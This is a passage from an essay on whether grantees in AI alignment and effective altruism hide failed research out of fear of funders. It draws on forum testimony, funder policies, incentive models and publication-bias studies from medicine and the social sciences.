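There is far more evidence that people fear funders than evidence of what funders do to them. Levine, who worked at Open Philanthropy, the dominant funder, wrote that it can be extremely hard to get honest, critical feedback from potential grantees because they often fear it could cost them funding. By default the staff got little pushback, and they worried that they were making avoidable mistakes nobody would point out. Because this admission went against the funder's interest, it deserves more weight than a complaint from a rejected applicant.

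Levine also described how strongly grantees react to small signals. If a program officer mentions that an activity might be good, a grantee will occasionally return with a major proposal for it, even if the grantee has good reasons to think it is a bad idea. Casual interest can lead people to plan extensively for something the funder never meant to support. Grantees who treat a passing remark as an instruction may also treat a program officer's disappointed tone as a threat, so a funder could discourage them from admitting failure without ever penalizing anyone for it.

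Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp gave the best-known account of this fear at the end of 2021, after they published a paper criticizing the methods of research on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe). Cremer wrote on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, that the paper had gone through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, and that some people had tried to prevent its publication, largely for fear of offending funders. She said these were often senior scholars, who told them in private that criticizing central figures in the movement could make it impossible to get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp added that they did not know whether these fears were justified.

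In the discussion that followed, Cremer said she had asked the senior scholars why they expected Open Philanthropy to react this way, and had found their arguments unconvincing. Her own experience with its staff suggested the opposite. She thought the funder might behave well while researchers lower in the hierarchy, who controlled junior people's jobs and grants, acted as if it would not. If she is right, researchers may stay quiet about failed work even if the funder tolerates failure. A junior researcher who wants to publish a null result needs the director's consent, and a director who fears losing the grant renewal can refuse without asking the program officer. One commenter suggested that senior colleagues may also cite the funder because this is easier than telling someone that a paper is weak, but offered no evidence that it had happened in this case.

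A former funder commented on the EA Forum that a grantee who relies too much on one funder has a reason to cater to it and keep quiet about possible criticism. The commenter praised Open Philanthropy as better than almost any other philanthropy at welcoming criticism, but argued that people were still intimidated. The commenter also thought that even anonymous surveys would not reveal what grantees think, because a specific complaint usually shows which grant it concerns and who is speaking. The same problem applies even more strongly to failed research. A four-person laboratory that wrote "our monitor caught no more sabotage than a keyword filter" in an anonymous form would identify itself.

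In early 2023 Ozzie Gooen, who runs a small research nonprofit called the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, wrote that upsetting a funder can feel like a lifetime ban from nearly all senior positions in effective altruism. He said there were only a few funders and their opinions seemed highly correlated. He had done some funding work and knew many of the funders personally, but they still made him nervous. He also asked whether an honest critique of one's managers was worth a 3 percent chance of resentment. For the nonprofit with the $1.6 million grant, a 3 percent chance that a resentful funder refuses to renew is an expected loss of $1.6 million × 0.03 × 0.75, or $36,000, while the benefits of speaking go mostly to other people.

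The comments on Gooen's post included some evidence against this argument. David Thorstad, a philosopher whose blog *Ineffective Altruism* is sharply critical of the movement, said he was regularly invited to speak at its events. He had found effective altruists more open to criticism than many other communities he belonged to, including highly educated ones. He also said that he had been frightened at times and couldn't promise that he would never suffer for what he wrote. Another commenter warned that people who control funding and work mainly with those who agree with them will hear friendly objections, and may conclude that everyone feels free to object.

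In a later exchange with Open Philanthropy's staff, Gooen (2025), in *Ozzie Gooen's Quick takes*, asked for more clarity about what the funder and the effective altruism community expect of each other. One example discussed was a staff member at the funder who takes offense at something a person has written, says nothing about it, and later doesn't fund them, so the person never learns why. Grantees therefore have difficulty testing whether the fear is justified. Suppose a funder declines 30 of 100 renewals for ordinary reasons and three more out of resentment, and sends all 33 grantees the same uninformative refusal. If they all suspect resentment, 30 are mistaken, but none of them can find out.

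An anonymous essay from January 2023, *It's been a rough few months, hasn't it?*, better known as "Doing EA Better", gives a pessimistic account of funding. Of its roughly ten contributors, most worked on existential risk, and most had insecure jobs that depended on grants or were living on savings while they applied for funding. They accepted that prominent funders were sincere in inviting criticism, but gave several reasons for distrusting the invitation. Grantmakers seemed to have similar backgrounds and opinions, donors and leading scholars had close social ties, and people had reportedly faced censorship from their superiors after criticizing prominent figures. The contributors expected word of a critic's views to spread among funders, so losing one could mean losing them all. They concluded that the only robust strategy for most people was to keep quiet.

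That last step concerns whether a grantee can replace lost money. The essay gives impressions of a closely connected network but cites no case of a funder refusing a grant because another funder was displeased. Later events are mixed evidence. Habryka kept running Lightcone after he criticized Open Philanthropy, but Wentworth lost a grant recommendation over his public statements.

Some people who reject the fear as a reason for silence concede that it has some basis. In early 2023, a staff member of LessWrong, the forum where much alignment research appears, published a post urging people to criticize funders anyway. He thought they overestimated the likelihood and harm of retaliation and underestimated how much silence damaged the community's understanding. But he also argued that people should accept the consequences if a funder did retaliate, because others can respond to an intolerant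 funder only if they see both the criticism and the refusal of funding. He acknowledged that he could take this risk because he had worked for years as a software engineer and could return to industry.

One reader replied that they had regarded such fears as social anxiety until an organization rejected their job application because they weren't convinced by longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. The organization was kind about it and gave its reason openly. This is a rare case in which someone could connect a lost opportunity to an opinion, although the opinion concerned the organization's basic aims rather than the quality of anyone's research.

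### Criticizing the funder and admitting failure

Nearly all of this testimony is about criticizing funders or the ideas they support, and so is the evidence from other fields. Nonprofit Quarterly reported that nearly every respondent to its survey thought it was almost impossible for foundations to get honest feedback, and the example it gave was a grantee telling a foundation that the foundation's strategy was wrong. A 2011 opinion column in Education Week described an "amiable conspiracy of silence" among education experts, who avoided blunt comments on large funders such as the Gates Foundation even when the foundations took no action against anyone. None of these people described a grantee that was afraid to say its own project hadn't worked.

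Funders may react differently to criticism than to reports of failed work. Criticism challenges the funder's judgment and may embarrass its staff, but it doesn't necessarily make the critic look less competent. Admitting failure may raise doubts about whether the grantee can do the work, even if it leaves the funder's strategy untouched. A funder that tolerates risk but resents criticism might forgive a failed experiment and punish a critic, while one that accepts criticism but insists on results might do the reverse. So evidence that grantees hesitate to criticize Open Philanthropy doesn't show that they hesitate to report null results to it.

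*It's been a rough few months, hasn't it?* separates shallow critiques, which propose small technical adjustments in the movement's own language, from deep critiques, which suggest that something fundamental is wrong or find fault with powerful people. It praises effective altruism for welcoming the shallow kind. A report that a monitor performed no better than a keyword filter is technical, so on this account it should be safe. But if a laboratory concluded that monitoring could never work on capable AI agents, and its funder had spent $50 million on monitoring, the report would also be a deep critique of the funder's strategy. If fear of funders does suppress reports of failure, it probably affects reports of abandoned research agendas more than reports of individual null results.

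Critics can protect themselves by staying anonymous, which researchers reporting their own failed projects cannot do. Omega's authors and the contributors to the 2023 essay all withheld their names. So did an entrant in an earlier criticism contest who, according to the essay, warned about the movement's conflicts of interest and its dependence on cryptocurrency billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. Anonymity works for critics because readers can check much of an argument about someone else without knowing who wrote it. A useful postmortem must describe the project, and in a small field the description reveals the team. Even if people feared criticizing others and admitting failure equally, we should therefore expect fear to prevent more admissions than criticisms.

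Omega's authors stayed anonymous because they thought signing would be professionally unwise, but this doesn't show that they feared funders. They could have been worried about future employers, colleagues, or Redwood's many friends as well as Open Philanthropy. Someone who objected to Omega's anonymity also posted from a throwaway account, though defending a laboratory that Open Philanthropy supported was unlikely to offend the funder. Another commenter took this as a sign that the fear of speaking went deeper than they had expected. If so, much of that fear must be of other people in the community, and a change in a funder's behavior would not remove it.

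No published survey appears to have asked alignment researchers whether worry about a funder has kept them from reporting their own failed work. The nearest equivalent comes from psychology. In a project published in 2021, Julia Rohrer and colleagues invited psychologists to submit statements about their own published findings in which they had lost confidence. Contributors had to accept responsibility for the problem, so a failed replication alone wasn't enough, and the project collected 13 statements. Rohrer and colleagues also ran an anonymous survey of scientists from several disciplines. Of a little over 300 respondents, 44 percent said they had lost confidence in at least one of their findings, and they had rarely made this public.

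People with doubts about their own work may have been more likely to volunteer as respondents, so 44 percent could be too high for scientists in general. Even half that rate would mean that many researchers are keeping quiet about results they no longer believe. Their fields get money from many agencies and universities, and no single philanthropic funder pays for most of the work. Embarrassment, loyalty to co-authors, and the effort of writing a correction can evidently keep people quiet without a dominant funder, and alignment researchers have the same reasons for silence.

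## What funders promise when they say they tolerate failure

A funder can do little about a researcher's embarrassment, but it can reduce the fear of losing the next grant by promising to tolerate failure. That promise can mean several things:

- The funder will pay for projects that are likely to fail.
- It will renew the grant of someone whose project failed.
- It will treat a grantee who reports a failure better than one who hides it.

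A funder can keep one of these promises without keeping the others. Venture capital firms expect most of the companies they back to fail, but they don't have to back a failed founder again. A foundation that renews every grant forgives failure, but gives grantees no reason to report it, because those who hide it get the same money. A funder could also refuse to renew a failed project but pay for six extra months if the grantee had warned it early.

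### What Coefficient Giving has written

In 2016 Open Philanthropy wrote that it was open to funding work "more than 90% likely to fail" if the expected value was high enough. It compared two $1 million grants, one certain to prevent 500 premature deaths and the other with a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, so it considered them equally promising. It expected a few very large successes to make up for many failures, and cited Katharine McCormick, who paid for the research that led to the contraceptive pill.

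This is a clear promise to fund risky projects. Open Philanthropy added that it would not insist on strong evidence, expert agreement or a case that outsiders would find convincing. But all of this concerns how it chooses grants. The closest it came to addressing what happens after a grant is made was a preference for supporting strong leaders with few or no strings attached. A laboratory with such a grant can drop a failed project and spend the rest of the money on a better one, but it still doesn't know whether it will get another grant.

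The current version, Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, keeps the principle and the example of the two grants but drops the statement about work that is more than 90 percent likely to fail. It is also more cautious, because Coefficient Giving suspects that its estimates are too optimistic more often than too pessimistic and treats this as a practical reason to favor safer options in some cases. Coefficient Giving also lists some of its disappointments. Gene-drive research against malaria has advanced the science but hasn't yet saved lives, most of the pandemic-preparedness funding its grantees advocated was never approved, and many of its science grants didn't materially advance their fields.

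Grantees may find it reassuring that Coefficient Giving admits some projects disappointed it. But its list describes areas of work rather than particular grantees, and none of the examples comes from AI safety, so grantees can't tell from it how the funder treated the people behind those projects.

Other parts of the page give a grantee with a failed project some reason to worry. Coefficient Giving looks for strong track records and reports that past performance predicts future results. It tries to fund only grantees with clear goals and legible outputs, and turns down projects if it isn't sure what success would look like. If a laboratory promised that its monitoring program would catch more sabotage than a keyword filter, and the program didn't, the failure would be obvious and would be relevant to the laboratory's next grant.

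However, the funder defines a good record as one of "execution or insight." That could include a well-run experiment with a null result, but the investigator would have to decide whether it does. Neither version of the text offers a grantee anything for disclosing a failure.

Renewal decisions would be better evidence than these texts, but little about them is public. Redwood's largest grants came after its correction but paid for different research, and Coordinal never had a grant to renew. When Coefficient Giving declines to renew a farm animal group's grant, it often funds a final year. That makes failure less damaging, but a grantee who concealed the problem until the last month could apparently get the same final year as one who reported it early.

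Even the promise to fund risky projects is hard for outsiders to check. Peter Hurford, in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, offered $1,500, later $2,000, to anyone who would compare the results of large foundations that make risky bets with those of funders that prefer proven programs. He gave up on the project in August 2017 because most big foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and the rest usually had none from before 2000. Checking whether funders renew failed grantees would also require data on outcomes, which Coefficient Giving's public database doesn't include.

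### The other funders of alignment research

The Survival and Flourishing Fund accepts risk through the way it combines its recommenders' opinions. Each recommender states how much they would value giving more money to each applicant. The fund's method favors an applicant with one strong supporter over one whom all the recommenders mildly like, so a risky project needs to convince only one of them. But grantees apply again in each funding round, and the recommenders change, so a recommender who understood why a grantee's last project failed may not be there to argue for the next one.

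EA Funds presented the Long-Term Future Fund to donors as a higher-risk choice. The managers' payout reports, which they later stopped writing, gave applicants some idea of how they weighed earlier work. Even a sincere promise of renewal may not help a researcher if the fund closes, as this one did. Someone whose first project had failed could have lost the chance of a second grant even with a sympathetic fund manager.

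UK AISI's Alignment Project only recently announced its first awards, so it has no record of renewals. It spends public money, and Coefficient Giving argues that governments are less free than philanthropists to support unproven ideas because they have to justify their decisions to voters. Karnofsky (2017), in *Projects, People and Processes*, adds that government funders often rely on fixed criteria and review panels. He thinks this suits funders who want to avoid seeming unfair or supporting poor work, but leaves less room for unusual bets.

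If the Alignment Project works this way, its grantees probably depend less on one official's goodwill. A panel might also recognize a null result as good work if the study was well designed. But no official could promise a particular researcher another grant.

### Why exploration requires patience with early failure

Economists have studied why someone who wants new ideas should forgive failures. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models a principal, who pays for work, and an agent, who does it over two periods, each ending in success or failure. A conventional method has a known chance of success. A new method is less likely to succeed at first, but if it does, the agent learns that it is better than the conventional one. The principal sees the results but not which method the agent used or whether the agent worked at all.

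Suppose a laboratory's usual method succeeds half the time. A new method either succeeds 80 percent of the time or never works, and the two possibilities are equally likely, so it has a 40 percent chance of success in the first year. If it fails, the laboratory goes back to the usual method. The expected number of successes depends on whether the funder pays for the second year regardless of the first:

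| | Usual method | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| Two years of funding, whatever happens | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.00 | 0.4 + (0.4 × 0.8) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 1.02 |
| Second year only after a success | 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75 | 0.4 + (0.4 × 0.8) = 0.72 |

A laboratory that wants as many successes as possible will try the new method if it is guaranteed both years of funding, and will stay with the usual one if an early failure ends its grant. A funder that welcomes risky proposals but doesn't renew grants after failures may therefore receive fewer risky proposals than it wants. Its promise to fund risky projects doesn't oblige it to forgive failure later, but the promise may have little effect if it never does.

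Manso works out the cheapest way to pay an agent to explore. The principal pays nothing for success in the first period, because the conventional method is more likely to produce it. The principal does pay for success in the second period, so an agent who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails.

For the riskiest methods, the principal may even have to pay the laboratory for an early failure. If the new method had only a 30 percent chance of success in the first year, a first-year failure would be 1.4 times as likely with it as with the usual method (70 percent against 50), and two successes in a row would be slightly less likely (24 percent against 25). A first-year failure would then be better evidence than two successes that the laboratory had tried the new method. But a laboratory that does no work also fails, so the principal has to combine this payment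 with a large enough reward for later success.

The principal must commit to this scheme in advance. A principal that sets pay one period at a time can't reproduce it, and in some cases can't get the agent to explore at all. Manso also finds that it can be worth keeping an agent even when dismissal would save the principal money, because the threat of dismissal discourages idleness but also pushes people toward safe methods. A laboratory experiment he later ran with a colleague supports the general idea. Participants explored more, and were more likely to discover a better business strategy, when the scheme tolerated early failure and rewarded later success than when they earned a fixed wage or ordinary performance pay. The threat of termination could weaken this effect.

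People may not believe a promise to tolerate failure, even a very specific one. Manso describes a team at Bank of America that tested new services in 25 branches, with a target failure rate of 30 percent. Only 10 percent of its experiments failed in the first year. The team's leader explained that it was still trying to win over the rest of the bank: "If we have too many failures, we just won't be accepted." The bank's executives considered raising the target to 40 percent. The team presumably chose safer experiments than the executives wanted because it worried about colleagues as well as the people who set the target.

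In Manso's model, both sides can see the failure, so the agent has nothing to disclose. The model gives funders a reason to renew grantees after failure, but it doesn't explain how a funder could learn about a failure that the grantee can hide.

### The Howard Hughes study

In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) looked for the same effect among working scientists. They compared investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private funder of biomedical research, with scientists who depended on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's main funder of medical research. HHMI chose people rather than projects, appointed them for five years at a time, and was lenient at the first renewal. Scientists it didn't renew received temporary funding while they looked for other support. NIH had shorter review cycles,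 required scientists to define their projects in advance, and was less forgiving at renewal.

The researchers tracked the work of 73 life scientists whom HHMI had appointed in 1993, 1994 and 1995 through 2006. HHMI picks people who are already doing well, so a simple comparison with other scientists would have been unfair. The researchers drew their comparison group from winners of prestigious early-career prizes, gave more weight to those who most resembled the HHMI investigators, and compared how each group's output changed over time.

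HHMI investigators published about 40 percent more papers than expected from the comparison group, and nearly twice as many papers in the top 1 percent by citations. They also produced about a third more flops, defined in the study as papers that did worse than the scientist's least-cited paper from before the appointment. They were more likely to change the direction of their research. In an account of the study reposted on the Guild of Scientific Troubadours blog (2009), Azoulay argued that funders should give incentives for "future performance, not performance today."

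The increase in flops is weaker evidence of risk-taking than the increase in highly cited papers and the changes of direction, because flops grew roughly in line with the total number of papers. It is unclear how much HHMI's tolerance for failure contributed to these results. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, point out that HHMI's grants were also larger and longer and came with fewer constraints, which makes it hard to attribute the results to any one feature. They asked American professors how hypothetical grants would change their research, and found that a grant's size and length had small effects.

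The study's main limitation on the question of candor is that it counted published papers and citations. If an HHMI investigator abandoned a project and never wrote about it, the project would not appear in the data. A flop is a published paper that few people cited, and it may report a successful but unexciting experiment. The increase in flops could mean that HHMI investigators were more willing to publish weak results, which would be a kind of openness, or that they took on more risky projects, and the study can't separate the two. It supports the view that patient funding produces more important work, but it doesn't show that patient funding makes scientists more open about failure.

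### Why a funder has to pay for early bad news

Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, study a case where an agent can hide failure from the principal. The agent first decides how hard to work, then learns privately how likely the project is to succeed. The principal wants to know this so that it can stop a bad project and save the rest of the money. It can't see how hard the agent worked, and it can't fine the agent for failing.

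Suppose a funder pays a laboratory to build a monitor, and halfway through the laboratory learns its chance of success. Careful work makes a good chance more likely:

| Prospect at the halfway point | Chance of success | How often, with careful work | How often, with careless work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| Doubtful | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Promising | 80% | 50% | 20% |

Careful work takes extra effort, which the staff value at $21,000. Finishing the project costs the funder another $500,000, and a success is worth $1 million to it, so it should prefer to stop any project with less than a 50 percent chance of success. In research, the staff's reward for success is mostly a better chance of another grant, but for simplicity I'll give it a dollar value.

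If the funder never stops a project, careful work leads to success 54 percent of the time and careless work 33 percent. A $100,000 reward for success therefore makes careful work worth $21,000 more to the staff, just enough to cover their extra effort. The reward costs $54,000 on average. The funder can also ask for a halfway report at no extra cost if it uses the report only for decisions that don't affect the project, such as whether to start a backup project at another laboratory. The reward still depends only on the result, so the laboratory loses nothing by reporting honestly.

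If the funder stops poor projects, a laboratory that admits that its project has poor prospects gives up a 10 percent chance of $100,000, so it will do this only if the funder pays it at least $10,000 for the admission. A $10,000 payment replaces the average reward the laboratory would otherwise have received, so the average cost is still $54,000. The funder also avoids an average loss of $400,000 on each poor project.

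If it also stops doubtful projects, the laboratory gives up a 40 percent chance of the reward, so the funder has to pay 40 percent of the reward for an admission. Laboratories with poor prospects will claim to have doubtful ones and collect the same amount. Careless laboratories have poor prospects more often, so the generous payment makes carelessness more attractive, and the funder has to raise the reward for success to compensate. Both amounts rise until careful work is worthwhile again:

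| What the funder does | Reward for success | Payment for an early admission | Payment for failure without warning | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never stops a project | $100,000 | none needed | $0 | $54,000 |
| Stops poor projects | $100,000 | $10,000 | $0 | $54,000 |
| Stops poor and doubtful projects | $175,000 | $70,000 | $0 | $105,000 |

Stopping the doubtful projects saves the funder another $30,000 on average but costs it an extra $51,000 in rewards. The funder does better to let them finish, even though it loses an average of $100,000 on each.

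Levitt and Snyder prove both points more generally. An agent who admits that a project is failing should be paid less than one who succeeds and more than one who fails without warning. The principal should also commit to finishing some projects that it expects to lose money on. In their model, the agent's chance of success can take any value between 0 and 1, and acting on bad news always makes it more expensive to motivate careful work. In the example, stopping the poor projects costs nothing extra because there are only three possible prospects.

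The payment for admitting failure can also be too high. If the funder offered $30,000 instead of $10,000 and kept the reward for success at $100,000, the staff would be $6,000 better off working carelessly, because careless work more often leads to an early admission of failure. A funder that wants honesty about failure therefore has to limit how generously it treats failure.

A funder's promise not to stop doubtful projects may also be hard to believe. Once a laboratory admits that it has only a 40 percent chance of success, the funder would save money by stopping the project. A laboratory that expects this will call the project promising, because a 40 percent chance of $100,000 is worth more than a certain $10,000. Levitt and Snyder find that a principal, such as a funder, is worse off if it can't commit, and sometimes does better by not asking for early warnings. One solution is to let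 the laboratory decide whether to stop. A laboratory with a poor prospect would then take the $10,000, and one with a doubtful prospect would continue.

Another way is for the principal to be too busy to interfere. Coefficient Giving's staff shortage may have this effect unintentionally, since investigators who check in every six months have few opportunities to stop a project, though they also hear about problems later.

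Applied to alignment grants, the result suggests that a laboratory should do best if its project succeeds, less well if it warns its funder early that the project is failing, and worst if it says nothing and fails. Extra months of funding would serve as the middle payment. Coefficient Giving's final year of funding for farm animal groups is similar, but it would reward candor only if it depended on early warning. Such payments would also reward a laboratory only for telling its funder, which it could do privately, so other researchers might never learn what went wrong.

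### Telling bad luck from bad work

Funders can't ignore failure, because some projects fail through carelessness or lack of skill, and funding those teams leaves less money for better ones. It is difficult to tell these failures from those of careful, skilled teams. Karnofsky wrote that funders usually have no quick way to measure a grant's progress and must rely heavily on their own judgment. He also thought the only good way to evaluate people was to work with them for an extended period. He bet on people, asked them detailed questions about their plans, and used the answers to check whether his trust was justified.

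How much one failure reveals depends on how risky the project was. Suppose half of all teams are capable and half are weak, and compare a long shot, at which capable teams succeed 10 percent of the time and weak teams 2 percent, with a safer project, at which they succeed 70 and 30 percent of the time:

| | Chance that the team is capable, after a failure | After a success |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.98) = 48% | 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.02) = 83% |
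| Safer project | 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70) = 30% | 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.30) = 70% |

A funder that really backs projects with a 90 percent chance of failure learns almost nothing about a team from one failure, so it has little reason to refuse renewal over it. But a single success greatly raises its opinion of a team, so if it can fund only some applicants, it will favor teams that have succeeded. After ten such failures in a row, the chance that the team is capable also falls to 30 percent. So even a fair and patient funder gives its grantees a reason to make their results look like successes.

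A funder can learn much more about a team from a good explanation of a failure than from the failure itself. Suppose that when a long shot fails, capable teams have an 80 percent chance of being able to explain clearly why, and weak teams have a 20 percent chance. The chance that a team is capable is then 79 percent after a failure with a clear explanation, almost as high as after a success, and 19 percent after a failure without one. A funder that reasoned this way would reward disclosure even if it had never promised to. But weak teams would have an incentive to learn to write convincing explanations, and explanations would become less informative as they did.

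An honest explanation can also reveal that the team did poor work. In its correction, Redwood blamed the instructions it had given its contractors, which showed both that the team had made a mistake and that it understood the mistake. A program officer could reasonably give more weight to either fact.

The investigator also has to persuade other people. In 2017 Karnofsky and Tuna, who approved Open Philanthropy's grants, were trying out a rule for each program officer's grants. They wanted to understand and be excited about at least half, and to see how someone who knew more might be excited about another 40 percent. For the remaining 10 percent they would rely entirely on the program officer's judgment, as long as the possible harm was manageable. A program officer might have had to use some of that 10 percent to renew a laboratory's grant after a failure that only a specialist could see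 as bad luck.

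## How grant-funded scientists and charities report failure

Nobody has counted how many alignment grants ended in failures that the grantees never reported. Researchers have made such counts in medicine and the social sciences by tracing what became of each project on a funder's list. Several of these studies covered funders with no stake in the results, so they indicate how much work goes unreported even when researchers have little reason to fear their funder.

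### Counting the missing studies

Readers can't see unpublished studies, but statisticians can guess at how many there are. Small studies give noisier results than large ones, so if nearly all the small published studies report large effects, others with disappointing results probably went unpublished. Researchers who applied this reasoning to 117 published trials of psychotherapy for depression inferred that 51 studies were missing and that the real effect was 37 percent smaller than the published one. But small trials can also show larger effects for other reasons, such as recruiting sicker patients, and readers can't tell from the papers alone which explanation is right.

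Driessen, Hollon and colleagues (2015), in *Does Publication Bias Inflate the Apparent Efficacy of Psychological Treatment*, used grant records to identify unpublished trials. They searched NIH records for 1972 to 2008 and found 57 grants for trials of psychotherapy for major depression. Two of the trials never started. Of the other 55, 42 led to a publication and 13 (24 percent) did not, although the researchers had allowed at least five years for one to appear. They then wrote to the investigators of the 13 unpublished trials and obtained data from 11.

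The average benefit of therapy over a control condition was 0.52 standard deviations in the 20 published trials and 0.20 in the six comparable unpublished trials. Combining them gives 0.39, so the therapy still helped, but less than the published trials suggested. With only six unpublished trials, chance could account for some of the difference.

Poor quality doesn't seem to explain why the 13 trials stayed unpublished. An independent person had assigned patients to treatments in seven of the nine unpublished trials that the team could assess, but in only a quarter of the published ones. This comparison somewhat favors the unpublished trials, because the team could ask their investigators about details that published papers often omit. As far as the team could establish, investigators had submitted only two of the 13 to journals, which rejected both. For the rest, they gave ordinary reasons,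 such as thinking the results uninteresting, having other obligations, or running into practical problems.

Time-sharing Experiments in the Social Sciences (TESS) provides an even cleaner list of experiments. Scholars submit proposals, such as asking two randomly chosen halves of a sample different versions of a question. If a proposal passes peer review, TESS runs the experiment on a representative sample of American adults, with money from the National Science Foundation. It requires samples large enough to detect the expected effect, so a null result from TESS rarely means that the study was careless or too small.

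In 2014 Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, reported what had happened to 221 TESS studies from 2002 to 2012. They searched for papers and emailed the authors of more than 100 studies that had left no trace. By the authors' own descriptions, 41 percent of the studies had strong results that supported most of the hypotheses, 37 percent had mixed results, and 22 percent had null results. The outcomes for the strong and null results were very different:

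| | Null results | Strong results |
|---|---|---|
| Written up | 35% | about 95% |
| Published | 20% | about 60% |
| Published, of those written up | 20 / 35 = 57% | 60 / 95 = 63% |

Someone who read only the published papers would have found null results in fewer than 10 percent of them.

The last row suggests that journals caused little of the gap directly. If authors had written up 95 percent of their null results and journals had accepted the same 57 percent, about 54 percent would have been published, only 6 points below the rate for strong results. This estimate is probably too high, since authors presumably wrote up their most interesting null results, and reviewers might have been harder on the rest.

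Of the researchers who had not written up a null result, 26 explained why in detail. Fifteen thought such a paper had no chance of publication, even if they found the result interesting. Nine had turned to other projects. The remaining two later published papers that supported their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples. Readers of those papers did not see the better test, which had not supported the hypotheses.

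Nobody in this group blamed the funder. They had little reason to, because TESS provides data for a single study and doesn't pay the researchers' salaries, so a null result would hardly endanger anyone's job. Researchers can lose interest in failed work, or expect others to have no interest in it, without pressure from a funder.

Ethics committees must approve research on people, so their lists include even projects without a funder. *Systematic Review of the Empirical Evidence of Study Publication Bias* includes a study of 285 projects that an Oxford committee approved between 1984 and 1987. About a sixth had no funding. Projects with statistically significant results were again more likely to lead to a publication.

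### A smaller gap ten years later

*The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments* (2025) repeats the TESS exercise for later projects. Researchers still tended not to write up insignificant results, but the tendency was substantially weaker than a decade earlier. The later projects coincided with the open science movement, which encourages researchers to share plans, data and null results. The paper suggests that scholars had come to value null results more.

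An earlier draft by Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2023), in *Knowledge Production Processes*, describes the method. They surveyed everyone who had applied to TESS between October 2012 and January 2018, including rejected applicants, and received answers about 544 of 794 proposals. Scholars who had published their results may have been more likely to respond, which would make the gap look smaller than it was. To check, the team traced a small random sample of studies whose authors had not replied and found the same pattern.

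TESS, the funder, never had a stake in the results, so its interests can't explain the improvement. If the open science movement caused the improvement, then norms among researchers can make them more candid even when their funder's attitude stays the same.

The draft also reports that about 74 percent of the 437 rejected proposals went ahead anyway, probably because researchers could buy cheaper samples online. The time applicants had for research best predicted whether they continued, and the size of their budget mattered little. Most of these applicants worked at universities that already paid their salaries. An independent alignment laboratory that loses its main grant may also lose its researchers, so it is presumably much less likely to continue.

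### What goes missing inside published papers

Researchers can publish a paper from a project and still hide a failure. In 2002 the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, Canada's main federal funder of health research, reviewed trials it had approved between 1990 and 1998, comparing the original plans of 48 trials with the 68 resulting papers. The plans and papers together contained 1,402 outcomes, which are things measured at a given time, such as blood pressure after six months.

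In the median trial, investigators reported 31 percent of the outcomes measuring a treatment's benefits, and 59 percent of those measuring its harms, in too little detail for researchers to combine them with results from other studies. They were more likely to report a benefit outcome in full if it was statistically significant. The difference is equivalent to reporting 73 percent of the significant outcomes in full and 50 percent of the others.

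Investigators also changed, dropped or added main outcomes in 19 of the 48 trials without telling readers. The changes favored significant results in nine trials, insignificant results in four, and both in five, and their direction was unclear in one. So investigators often changed their plans for reasons other than hiding bad news, but readers who never saw the plans couldn't tell which changes were innocent.

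The reviewers also asked the investigators whether they had left anything out. Of the 35 who answered the initial question, 28 said they had not, although the reviewers had found unreported outcomes in their trials. Some had probably forgotten, or didn't think of a dropped measurement as an omission. The answers would have been badly misleading without the plans to compare them with. Surveys of alignment grantees would have the same weakness, even if the respondents were honest.

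### What the largest public funder achieves

The NIH's position in American medical research is somewhat like Coefficient Giving's in alignment research. In *Publication of NIH funded trials registered in ClinicalTrials.gov*, Ross, Tse and colleagues traced 635 trials that the agency had at least partly funded and that ended before 2009. Within 30 months of completion, 46 percent had appeared in a medical journal. By the last search, typically 51 months after completion, 68 percent had. The unpublished trials had enrolled or planned to enroll about 60,000 people.

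These figures show that a dominant funder can pay for large, expensive projects and still get no public account of many of them. The NIH also had a great deal of leverage, since academic scientists usually need further grants. The figures don't show that investigators hid failures, because Ross and colleagues did not record whether the results were good or bad.

A later rule gave the NIH more power to require reporting. American law requires investigators on certain trials to enter their results in a federal database, whether or not a journal publishes them. Heidt reports in *NIH Fails to Enforce Rules for Reporting Clinical Trial Results* that government inspectors found only about half of the scientists running NIH-funded trials in 2019 and 2020 had done this properly. The NIH had not ensured that the rest reported on time. Grantees may therefore say nothing about a project because their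 funder never makes them report it, which is almost the opposite of staying silent out of fear.

Even the list of projects can be incomplete. *Failure to Report Study Findings in Timely Manner Erodes Public Trust* describes a review of 413 NIH-funded trials involving children. Investigators had registered 86 percent of them, but only 64 percent before the trial began. Investigators who wait until they know their results to register may leave out the failures. CIHR now monitors whether its grantees register their trials, and its *Clinical Trial Registration and Results Disclosure Policy* records that 92 percent of the trials it first funded in 2022 are registered.

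Researchers who count unreported projects need to look beyond journals. Bruckner, writing for the campaign group TranspariMED, summarized a study of American clinical trials. Of the trials with available results, about a quarter had them only in the federal database and about half only in journals. Someone who searched only journals would have counted the first group as unreported. The same mistake is easy to make with alignment research, where a team may report a null result in a forum post and never write a paper.

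### When the funder wants a particular result

Drug companies are the clearest example of funders that benefit from good news. Before the psychotherapy study, Erick Turner and colleagues had followed 74 antidepressant trials that companies had submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which therefore knew every result. As Driessen and colleagues recount, the FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published all but one of these as positive. Of the 36 it judged negative or questionable, 22 never appeared in journals, 11 appeared in a form that made the result look positive, and only three appeared in a way that agreed with the FDA's judgment.

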